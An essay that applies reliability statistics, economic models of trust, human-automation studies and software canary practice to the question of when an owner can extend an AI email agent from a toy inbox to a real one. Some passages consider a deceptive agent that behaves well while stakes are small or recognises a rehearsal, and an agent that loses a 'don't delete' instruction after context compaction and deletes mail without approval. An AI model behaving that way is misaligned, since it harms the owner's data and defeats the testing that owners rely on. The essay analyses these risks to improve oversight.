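A similar problem occurs in public policy, where programmes that do well in a pilot often achieve less when governments expand them. The economist John List and his co-authors explain this partly by the people and circumstances in a pilot, which tend to be unusual. Volunteers may be keener than the general population, and the first few teachers hired may be better than the next thousand. An owner's trial of an agent has the same weakness when the owner picks tidy messages and watches every step.

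Another part is luck combined with selection. Organisations expand the pilots that looked best, and some of those looked good by chance. If an owner tries five setups that each fail in 10% of sessions, there is a 48% chance that at least one completes 20 sessions without a failure. If the owner then adopts that one, its record overstates its reliability, even if the job stays the same. The 13.9% bound is correct for a setup chosen in advance but too low for the best of five.

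The comparison with public policy is limited because a policy pilot usually measures an average benefit, which can shrink a little without harming anyone. An owner worried about deletion cares about rare failures, which a small sample measures much less accurately than an average.

### Partners who behave well because the stakes are small

Economists have also studied trials that the other party has a motive to pass. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision-maker who must choose whether to trust someone with uncertain motives and can judge that person only by their actions. The person being judged benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or doing useful work, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend while little is at stake.

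Suppose a dishonest assistant could steal 1 unit during a trial or 125 units afterwards, and any theft ends the arrangement. The assistant would expect to steal more by waiting if it thought it had more than a 0.8% chance of getting the full job. Nearly every dishonest assistant would then behave as well in the trial as an honest one, so a clean record wouldn't help the employer tell them apart. An employer who was 50% confident that the assistant was honest before the trial should still be about 50% confident afterwards, however long the trial lasted. If dishonest assistants instead revealed their dishonesty in 30% of sessions, nine clean sessions would raise that confidence to 96%.

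Starting small can nevertheless expose bad partners. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who are unsure of each other. They decide together how much is at stake, and each chooses whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start low and rise over time, and the partners' behavior quickly shows whether they are good or bad. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic both were at the start. A project summary on the grants database Grantome explains that low early stakes can induce a party with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation to cheat early, when cheating does little damage. It gives the example of arms-reduction treaties, which countries usually agree to in phases because a large agreement would be disastrous for a country that kept its side while the other cheated.

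Whether a bad partner cheats early depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose they grow by a factor g at each step, and the partner values a gain at the next step at δ times the same gain now. Waiting one step then multiplies the value of cheating by δg. If δ is 0.9 and the stakes grow by 10% at each step, δg is 0.99, and a bad partner does best to cheat at once. If the stakes instead jump from a toy inbox to a real one 125 times as large, δg is above 100 and the same partner waits, which makes the jump close to the worst possible schedule for exposing a deceiver.

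Raising the stakes gradually doesn't guarantee quick exposure either. Watson contrasts the quick separation with the outcome in his earlier work, where the partners can renegotiate. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who passes information to a decision-maker who may be biased. When the possible bias is large, the stakes again start small and grow, but a biased decision-maker sometimes imitates an unbiased one, and each unbiased decision improves their reputation only gradually. The adviser doesn't even want early exposure, because communication with a biased decision-maker is still useful and would end once the bias was known. So a record built under the same cautious schedule can reveal a great deal or rather little.

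Small stakes are informative only if a bad partner prefers a small gain now to the chance of a larger one later, and only if the other side notices the betrayal. In the models, each partner is also a fixed type, with the same motives in the small deal and the large one.

An agent that obeys "don't act until I tell you to" in a small inbox does so because the instruction is still in its context, not because it is waiting for a better opportunity. It can lose the instruction later without having a hidden aim or knowing that the stakes have risen. The trial still misleads the owner for the same statistical reason as in Sobel's model. Agents that will lose the instruction and agents that will keep it behave identically while P(C) is zero.

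The remedy depends on the cause, and a lost instruction is much easier to test for than deception. A full-size rehearsal on a copied inbox should expose a lost instruction fairly reliably, but a deceptive agent that recognised the rehearsal would behave well again. Raising the stakes slowly can tempt a deceptive agent into cheating early, but it can't make an instruction disappear before the context fills.

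### What small trials are good for

Small trials are still useful because many faults don't depend on the size of the task. An agent may misread dates, connect to the wrong account or ignore a rule from the first message, and a test inbox exposes these faults with little effort and without risk to anything valuable. If a fault appears in a quarter of sessions, 20 sessions have a 99.7% chance of revealing it. A failed trial is also more informative than a successful one. An agent that deletes mail without approval when it has 40 messages and a recent instruction is unlikely to do better with 5,000.

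A trial can justify confidence about the full job if there is a good causal argument that the differences between the two don't matter. For example, a credential that doesn't allow deletion works the same way on the first request and the 5,000th. One refused deletion in a test account, using the same type of credential, is therefore better evidence that the agent won't delete mail than months in which it could have done so but didn't.

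An owner can also change the real job to resemble the trial. If the agent handles 5,000 messages in 100 fresh sessions of 50, and each session begins with the rule, P(C) is zero in the real job as well. The number of sessions still matters, since an agent that fails in 1% of sessions has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. But the owner is now extrapolating from a few sessions to many of the same kind, so the rule of three applies.

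Past experience can show how test results relate to real use. Musa and Ackerman describe engineers at Hewlett-Packard who tested the built-in software of two computer terminals. Tests put far more strain on the software than customers did, so the engineers compared the first terminal's test results with its failures in use and found that testing produced failures about 48,000 times faster. They applied that factor to the second terminal's tests and predicted a failure rate of 1.41% per year. The observed rate was 1.58%. The prediction was close, but it depended on field data from a similar product, which an owner handing over an inbox for the first time doesn't have. A firm that has already moved hundreds of inboxes might have such data, and could collect more through canary releases.

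Littlewood and Strigini suggest separately estimating the chance that a causal argument is wrong and, to be cautious, assuming that the system fails whenever it is. Suppose an owner has 300 clean small sessions, which put p₀ below about 1%, and is 90% sure that the real job won't trigger compaction. The cautious estimate of the failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. Ten times as many clean sessions would lower it only to 10.1%. Almost all the remaining doubt is about compaction, and the owner can reduce it much faster by running one full-size session on a copy and checking the log for a summary written by the harness.

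## How people extend trust from small tasks to larger ones

A small trial without errors supports only limited conclusions about a bigger job, but few owners calculate confidence bounds before connecting an agent to their real inbox. They go by how much they have come to trust the agent, and Yue says she trusted hers too readily. Experiments on people and records of how they use coding agents give some idea of whether others would do the same.

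### What well-calibrated trust looks like

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match a person's level of trust. An owner may trust an agent and still check its work because checking takes little effort.

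Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can reliably do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

Trust that is right on average can still be wrong when it matters, so Lee and See added two more measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an agent's reliability drops from 99% to 70% and its owner's trust drops only from 95% to 93%, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts of a system or to the whole. With high functional specificity, a person might trust an agent to find files but not to send email. With high temporal specificity, trust adjusts over time and as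 the situation changes, including when those changes affect what the system can do.

An agent performs the same function in a toy inbox and a real one. An owner could therefore have a separate, accurate level of trust for every kind of task (functional specificity) and still be wrong to apply the toy inbox's level to the larger one. To avoid this error, the owner also needs to adjust trust to the situation, which requires knowing which features of the situation matter.

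Lee and See also described three kinds of information that support trust: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A trial mostly provides information about performance. The owner has to guess at the process, and cannot learn about compaction from seeing 40 emails handled well.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people judge an AI system afresh when it moves to a new task. Their 240 participants each worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten trials. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

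On each trial, participants either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. The simpler analysis adjusts less for people who give high estimates on every task, so 3 is the safer figure. Two people who finish a task with estimates of 90% and 50% would therefore start the next one 12 to 17 points apart, even though the tasks are unrelated. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference once the analysis included the participant's impression of it.

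Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over of trust as a departure from rational behaviour, which seems too strict. Participants were using one assistant, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, so a sensible person would carry some trust over. Doing so was misleading here because the researchers had set the assistant's accuracies far apart. An owner's experience with an agent is likewise relevant, but the owner can't tell how relevant.

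Within a task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) required. This slow updating works against overconfidence after a trial without failures. An owner who starts at 50%, with every success rate equally likely, should reach about 95% after 20 successes in a row, but one who updates half as far reaches only about 73%. Slow updating is a problem later, when trust is already high and the agent starts to fail. One failure should lower an estimate of 95% to about 91%, but an owner who updates half as far lowers it only to 93%.

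If owners are overconfident after a trial, the reason may be how much they trusted the agent beforehand. In this experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation raised a participant's starting estimate by about 8 points. People who knew more about AI also started higher, which suggests that expertise like Yue's does not prevent overconfidence.

Participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they had a stronger belief in it, and less likely when they were more confident in their own ability. In the analysis that included both factors, raising belief in the AI from 50% to 90% roughly doubled the odds of delegation.

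Participants had only a bonus of up to £3 at stake, and they learned the correct answer after every trial. Someone who hands their inbox to an AI agent gets no such feedback, so their beliefs about its accuracy are probably less accurate than the participants' were.

### Trust that changes with the task

An experiment with OpenClaw itself seems to point the other way. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use it for five everyday jobs and rate it after each one on scales from 1 to 5. The students knew chatbots well, but none had used an agent of this kind.

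| Job | How well it went | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with sending email, and they wanted to approve that job far more than any other. The agent sent the email without a preview. All 20 students raised this in their comments, including one who had told the agent to send the message but still thought it should have paused. High stakes alone don't explain the low trust, because an error in the submission check could have cost the student a grade. In that job, though, the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before acting.

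Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning the user is unhappy because the agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. It also happened on a smaller scale in the planning job, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a new file.

The email job also got the lowest rating for how well it went, so some of the lack of trust may be disappointment with the result. It differed from the other jobs in several ways at once, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the students minded more that the email couldn't be undone or that someone else would see it. None of the jobs involved deleting anything.

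The whole study was also a trial in the sense used here, with made-up documents and a test email account. The students seem to have understood that this differed from real use, since they tended to agree that they would hesitate to use the agent with real personal accounts (3.85 out of 5) and that they were comfortable with it only in a low-risk setting (4.00).

### How both findings can hold

Biswas and colleagues asked people how likely the AI was to be right, while the students in the other experiment said how much they trusted the agent with a job and whether it should ask before acting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry an impression of the agent's competence from task to task but decide separately for each task how much freedom to give it.

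A small calculation shows how one belief can lead to different permissions. Let b be the chance that the agent gets an action right, L the cost of an error, and c the cost of checking first. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − b) × L > c.

Suppose b, a person's confidence that the agent will succeed, is 95% for every task, and a check takes half a minute. If a failed file search wastes one minute, the expected loss is 0.05 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. If a bad email takes an hour to fix, the expected loss is three minutes, so checking is worthwhile. A person with the same confidence in the agent on every task would therefore behave exactly as the students did.

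The carry-over is also only partial. If 3 or 4 points in every 10 come from the previous task, the other 6 or 7 can still depend on the new one.

Neither result offers much protection when the job grows. The students became careful when the kind of action changed, from looking things up to sending something. Moving from 40 emails to 5,000 doesn't change the kind of action, so it gives an owner no cue to be careful, and the belief carried over from the trial would seem to be about the same task. Even an owner who wants to give approval may not get the chance, as with Yue, who had asked for exactly what the students wanted but did so in the chat.

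### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Earlier experiments studied how people generalise from an AI's answers. The models tested are now very old, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the results are still informative about people.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples in which a person estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then could revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. The researchers trained a small model to predict when people would, and it predicts that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%). A right answer to an easy question does little to raise their confidence on a hard one, but a wrong answer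 to an easy question lowers it a lot.

This matters because people choose what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues measured its performance as

Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of use that people give to that question after getting to know the model. A better model can score worse. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, and its users realise this and ask it nothing else. It is right every time. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If its users conclude that it is good at maths and divide their questions equally among the three subjects, it is right two thirds of the time.

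The researchers then compared eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When errors were penalized so heavily that people would use a model only if they were 99% confident in it, GPT-4 came last. The gap was narrow, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the best of the small models. The comparison also relied on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted rather than actual beliefs. This is weak evidence for the plausible idea that a more capable model can give people misplaced confidence.

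Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed a reason for such mistakes. On their account, people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. If δ_H is how difficult a task is for people and δ_A how difficult it is for the AI, a person acts as though its difficulty for the AI were

λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection).

One study compared people's predictions of ChatGPT's performance with its actual results on 414 school maths problems. The 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants put its chances at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy work and underestimated it on hard work. Their expectations were high overall, with 43% of all predictions at exactly 100%.

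Experience didn't fully correct this. In a second experiment, participants chose between a human and the AI 60 times and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would solve 72% overall. But 34% of participants ended up giving everything to the AI, which would solve 66%. That share was 15% when the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", without a name or human-sounding text. An agent that chats over WhatsApp like a colleague is closer to the humanlike version, which misled more people.

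*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

None of these experiments involved a standing constraint or a long job, but projection would explain why the danger in a large inbox is so hard to foresee. For a person, sorting the 3,000th email is more boring than sorting the third, but no harder. A human assistant told not to delete anything without permission might get careless after a few hours, but would still remember being told. An owner who pictures the agent as that assistant will expect worse filing towards the end, but won't expect the agent to lose the instruction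 entirely.

### Whether meeting failures makes people more careful

If easy successes build the wrong kind of confidence, letting people see the system fail might help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not, although still not completely.

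The results of Vafa and colleagues fit with this, since wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. Failures can also put people off too much. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents equally unhelpful answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. Half saw answers about a subject similar to the question's, and half saw answers that no person would have given. After the odder errors, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more natural ones. The chatbot was usually right, so the strangeness of an error was a poor guide to the chatbot's quality.

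If an agent makes a mistake in a trial that anyone might make, such as filing an invoice under the wrong heading, people may not lower their trust in the agent enough.

A failure in a small trial also has to be relevant to the larger task to be a useful warning. An owner who sees an agent misfile a newsletter learns to check its filing, but that doesn't help if the agent loses an instruction when its context is compacted.

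Trusting people aren't necessarily careless. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well the system is performing.

### What people do as they gain experience

What people say about delegation does not reliably predict what they do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals spend half an hour on a data analysis with a coding agent. The participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce an invalid result. In 11 of the 15 submissions with a working model,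 the agent had built the quantity to be predicted from the same data it used to predict it, so the model looked very accurate but gave the user no useful information.

Usage records avoid the problem of what people say. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could switch on full auto-approval and let it run. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose as well, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's stop.)

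These numbers could mean that people become complacent and stop checking an agent's actions once it has behaved well a few hundred times. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve every step stop paying attention to what they approve.

The company's February study suggests instead that people change how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work while they watch, and step in when something goes wrong. The main evidence is the rise in interruptions, since people who had stopped watching would interrupt less.

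That evidence is suggestive at best. The rise is only four percentage points, and The Decoder reported it under a heading saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Only about a third of the interruptions supplied missing information or corrections. In others, the agent was slow, the user already had what they needed, or the user wanted to take over. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more input however closely they watched.

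The users who reached 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so these users averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked the agent had left by then. Some of the rise in auto-approval may therefore reflect who stayed rather than growing trust.

Later data add to the evidence that users become complacent about approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. A high rate is expected because most requests are harmless. But in an experiment, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and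 about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, and 13.6% is probably too low for people guarding their own files. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout. Part of the decline could still reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since the fastest may have been careless from the start.

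People seem to read some of what an agent shows them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may disagree with plans more often than with single commands, but it is also easier to pay close attention to one plan than to the 200th command of an afternoon.

Each reading may be right about part of the behaviour. Approving every step seems to offer weak protection in a long session, so users may lose less than expected by giving it up. But the testers' results don't show that people who switch to auto-approval watch the agent well, and no one has tested those people with a dangerous command in the same way. Records from coding also may not apply to email, because a programmer can run tests afterwards and there are no such tests for an inbox.

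Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans run with the automated check by default. Future records will be harder to interpret as evidence of trust, because a user who never approves anything may just have left the settings alone.

### The argument that people delegate too little

Anthropic concluded from its February study that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Half of all turns in Claude Code ended within about 45 seconds, and even at the peak in January 2026, only one in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours.

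The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Anthropic partly concedes, because a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. An agent may take only minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models improved over those months, so the figures don't show that less supervision would have been safe in August. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it gains when people delegate more.

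The argument is still worth taking seriously because several of the experiments found that people trusted too little. Participants updated at half speed after successes, underestimated ChatGPT on hard problems, and turned away from a good parenting chatbot because its mistakes were odd. Someone who never gives an agent access to a real inbox avoids Yue's problem but has to sort 5,000 emails by hand.

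The same person can trust an agent too much on some tasks and too little on others. The maths experiment found too much confidence on easy problems and too little on hard ones. An owner might refuse to let an agent draft a difficult letter, which it would do well and which the owner would read anyway, but let it clear out old mail unsupervised because that task is easy. Telling people to delegate more, or less, would correct one of these errors and make the other worse.

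An owner who delegates too little to an AI agent loses some time every week but can change course at any point, while one who delegates too much may lose their inbox in an evening. For irreversible actions, it is therefore reasonable to trust an agent somewhat less than the evidence supports.

### The effect of size alone

None of the studies here varies only the size of a job. Biswas and colleagues changed the task and the AI's accuracy together and kept every block at ten trials. The students' jobs differed in kind and were all short. The experiments on generalising covered different questions, not a larger number of the same ones.

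In the February study, Anthropic compared simple and complex work by customers who build their own agents. A human was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. But writing a compiler differs from editing one line of code in far more than length, and the customers may differ too, so task length alone may not explain the gap. The closest result is the fall in refusals from 17% to 5% as sessions went on, but it measures how attention declines during a job rather than how people decide beforehand whether a good record on a small job justifies handing over a large one.

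An experiment on that decision would be fairly cheap. Participants would watch an agent handle 40 emails without a mistake. The researchers would then offer them the same agent for another 40, 400 or 4,000 emails of the same kind, and record which permissions they granted and how often they planned to check. If their choices were the same at every size, people would be treating the larger job as a repetition of the small one. The researchers could also tell half of the participants that a long job may cause the agent to lose earlier instructions, to test whether a one-sentence explanation is enough to make them more careful.

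## Staged rollout: moving from trial to full access in steps

A program can pass its tests and then fail with real customers, so software engineers usually release it through a staged rollout. They extend its access or audience in steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before. An owner who moves an agent straight from a toy inbox to a real one skips these intermediate steps.

### How new software reaches its users

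A cautious release can include five stages, though many teams skip some of them:

1. In a test environment, engineers run the new version on artificial data, away from the live system.
2. In a dry run, the new version works on real data, but the software only records its actions and doesn't carry them out.
3. In a canary release, a small share of real use goes to the new version, and engineers compare it with the rest.
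4. In gradual expansion, that share grows for as long as the results stay good.
5. In a rollback, engineers return to the old version because something has gone wrong.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company's engineers run large services, gives a worked example of the third stage. Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests. If everyone gets it at once, the whole service has that error rate until engineers fix it. If the new version gets only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 20%, or 1%. A rise that small is easy to miss overall, so engineers track the canary (the part of the service on the new version) separately from the control (the part still on the old one).

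The canary has to be large enough and last long enough to represent the full release. The more varied the requests, the more of them the canary needs. A team that releases daily can't run a canary for a week, and a canary run at a quiet hour will miss faults that only appear under heavy traffic. Google recommends choosing a few measures that reflect what users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses, and no more than about a dozen. It also warns against replacing the whole system and comparing before with after, because usage changes over time. For example, a Monday release would compare a working day with a weekend.

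According to *Canary analysis* (2018), Google's automated system tests whether a canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy. Both can go wrong together, so Google's engineers also use absolute targets.

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those users would notice (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). The estimate is Waze's own and concerns ordinary software, but it suggests that even an established canary process does not prevent most incidents.

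### A sample of real use and a toy account

A canary is a small sample of real use. If engineers pick 5% of requests at random, those requests contain roughly the same mix of ordinary, odd and hostile ones as the other 95%. The canary's error rate therefore estimates the error rate of a full release, and a bigger sample makes that estimate more precise. The messages in a toy inbox are not a random sample of real mail, because the owner wrote or chose them. Adding more of them only improves the estimate of how the agent handles toy messages.

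Google's engineers have a similar complaint about artificial traffic, which can exercise most of a program's code but puts the program into few of the states that real use produces. It can also be dangerous, because artificial orders sent to a billing system might charge real customers. If engineers avoid those parts of the program, they leave them untested. Likewise, an owner who withholds permission to delete during a trial makes the trial safer but leaves the agent's use of that permission untested.

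One alternative is to copy real traffic to the new version and discard its responses, which is close to a dry run. This works less well when later actions depend on the effects of earlier ones. If an agent "deletes" a message in a dry run and then finds it still in the inbox, it may conclude the command failed and try something more drastic. Running the agent on a complete copy of the mailbox avoids this, since deletions take effect in the copy.

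A trial on a small share of real mail can miss failures that appear only in a full-length session. For long jobs such as video encoding, Google advises that a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. In a large inbox job, that unit is the whole session. A company with 10,000 customers can give a new agent to 500 of them, and each of those 500 jobs will be full size. A single owner who gives the agent 5% of one inbox tests it on only part of a job. On the assumptions used earlier (5,000 messages of 500 tokens each, and compaction at 160,000 tokens), that part is 250 messages, or 125,000 tokens. The harness never compacts the history at that size, so this canary, like the toy inbox, can't reveal failures caused by compaction.

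The owner also has no older agent to use as a control. A reasonable substitute is to sort 100 randomly chosen messages by hand before seeing what the agent would do with them, and then compare the two sets of decisions.

### Faults that appear only at full volume

Even a well-chosen canary can miss a fault that depends on total volume. Suppose a new version makes k times as many database requests as the old one for the same work, and a share s of users has it. With the normal load on the database set to 1, the new load is

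1 + (k − 1)s.

If k is 2 and the database can handle 1.5 times its normal load, canaries at 5% and 25% both pass, but the database is overloaded once the share goes above 50%. The problem doesn't show up in error rates at the smaller shares. Someone watching the database load could predict it, just as an owner who watches the token count can predict compaction.

Demand can also rise after the rollout is complete. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes Christmas Eve in 2011, when people following Santa's journey online sent the company's satellite-image service 25 times its normal peak traffic. A canary on an ordinary day would not have tested that load. An inbox agent faces a similar but smaller surge when its owner returns from a month's leave.

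Other faults take time to appear. A half-hour canary can't show what happens in a session that stays open for weeks, and it is likely to end before the owner discovers that an invoice is missing.

### What current guidance recommends

The most complete government advice on widening an agent's access is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA (the US cyber security agency) and four other agencies. The agencies recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to withdraw it. They want a human to approve actions where errors could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions those are. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk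 and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out most real inboxes.

In Singapore, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. It does not list the amount of data among these controls. IMDA does recommend testing "at scale", by which it means many runs over varied datasets to catch rare behaviour. An organisation could follow that advice with thousands of tests that each fit easily in the context window.

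IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on OpenClaw recommends checking that the agent still asks for human approval in different scenarios, including "a long multi-step process", and that it behaves properly when a person refuses. For example, an agent asked to "clean up the folder" should pause, show a preview and wait before deleting files. IMDA also warns that an agent may "forget" approval rules that exist only in a prompt. But the study doesn't specify how long the test process should be, so an owner could follow the advice by testing on a folder of only 40 files.

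*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes "graduated authority" for markets in which people and agents delegate to each other. An agent that had earned little trust would face mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, and would gain freedom as its reputation grew. The paper warns that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An owner who tests an agent only on a toy inbox inflates its record in the same way, even if the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone. The paper also recommends that whoever delegates a task check how full the agent's context window is, which is the closest any of this guidance comes to the mechanism behind compaction failures.

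OpenClaw's advice on approval settings and sandboxing covers how to enforce a limit but not when an owner should relax one.

None of this advice on testing or widening access includes a trial on as much data as the real job involves. This may change, because IMDA is also developing guidelines for testing agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI.

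The advice also rests on judgement and experience rather than outcome data. It is sensible, but nobody has measured how much harm it prevents. The joint guidance doesn't compare organisations that widened access in phases with those that didn't, and Tomašev and colleagues present a design rather than an experiment. IMDA's framework does include case studies. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech reports network configuration problems and tiring approval requests from that phase. The automation company Dayos reports that replacing its IT ticketing system with an agent took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences. Neither organisation reports how often its agents made mistakes before and after it gave them more freedom.

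### Waymo's freeways

Waymo expanded its driverless taxi service to freeways, then withdrew that access. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, though the order covered only California.

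According to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), city service continued because the cars could still use surface streets. Freeway driving was a separate permission, so the regulator could remove it without shutting down the whole service. An owner can arrange an agent's access the same way, so that an agent that loses permission to delete can still read and label.

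Waymo also had a far longer record than any inbox trial will produce. Its own published analyses cover many millions of miles and report far fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks. A system with a good average over that many miles can still have a serious weakness in a rare situation, such as a closed freeway lane.

In any staged rollout, some faults will appear only after an expansion, so the ban doesn't prove that Waymo expanded too quickly. But this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems halted its freeway rides in California, so whatever the company did after the first halt wasn't enough. The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order also covers driverless testing, so the company can't gather more driverless experience on those roads in the meantime.

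An inbox owner has no regulator to step in, so it helps to decide beforehand which results would end the rollout. Withdrawing an agent's permission to delete prevents further losses but doesn't bring back deleted mail, and a fault saved in the agent's notes can persist after the owner restores an older version of the software. For an OpenClaw agent that an attacker has compromised, the *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) recommends rebuilding from a known good state and including the agent's persistent memory in the recovery. The same precaution makes sense after an ordinary failure if the agent may have saved a false record of what it is permitted to do.

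### The inbox job in four steps

Here is how an owner could apply all this to the inbox of 5,000 messages, using a model with a 200,000-token window.

**The agent runs over the whole real inbox with read-only access.** The owner connects the account with a credential that can read mail but not change it, and removes the agent's tools for sending messages and browsing the web, since the real inbox may contain hostile email. The agent's workspace should stay writable, because OpenClaw otherwise skips its note-saving turn. The agent lists what it would archive or delete, with its reasons and any filter it would use, and the owner compares the list with the 100 messages sorted by hand. If all 100 match, the error rate is probably below 3%, which could still mean 150 mistakes in the full inbox.

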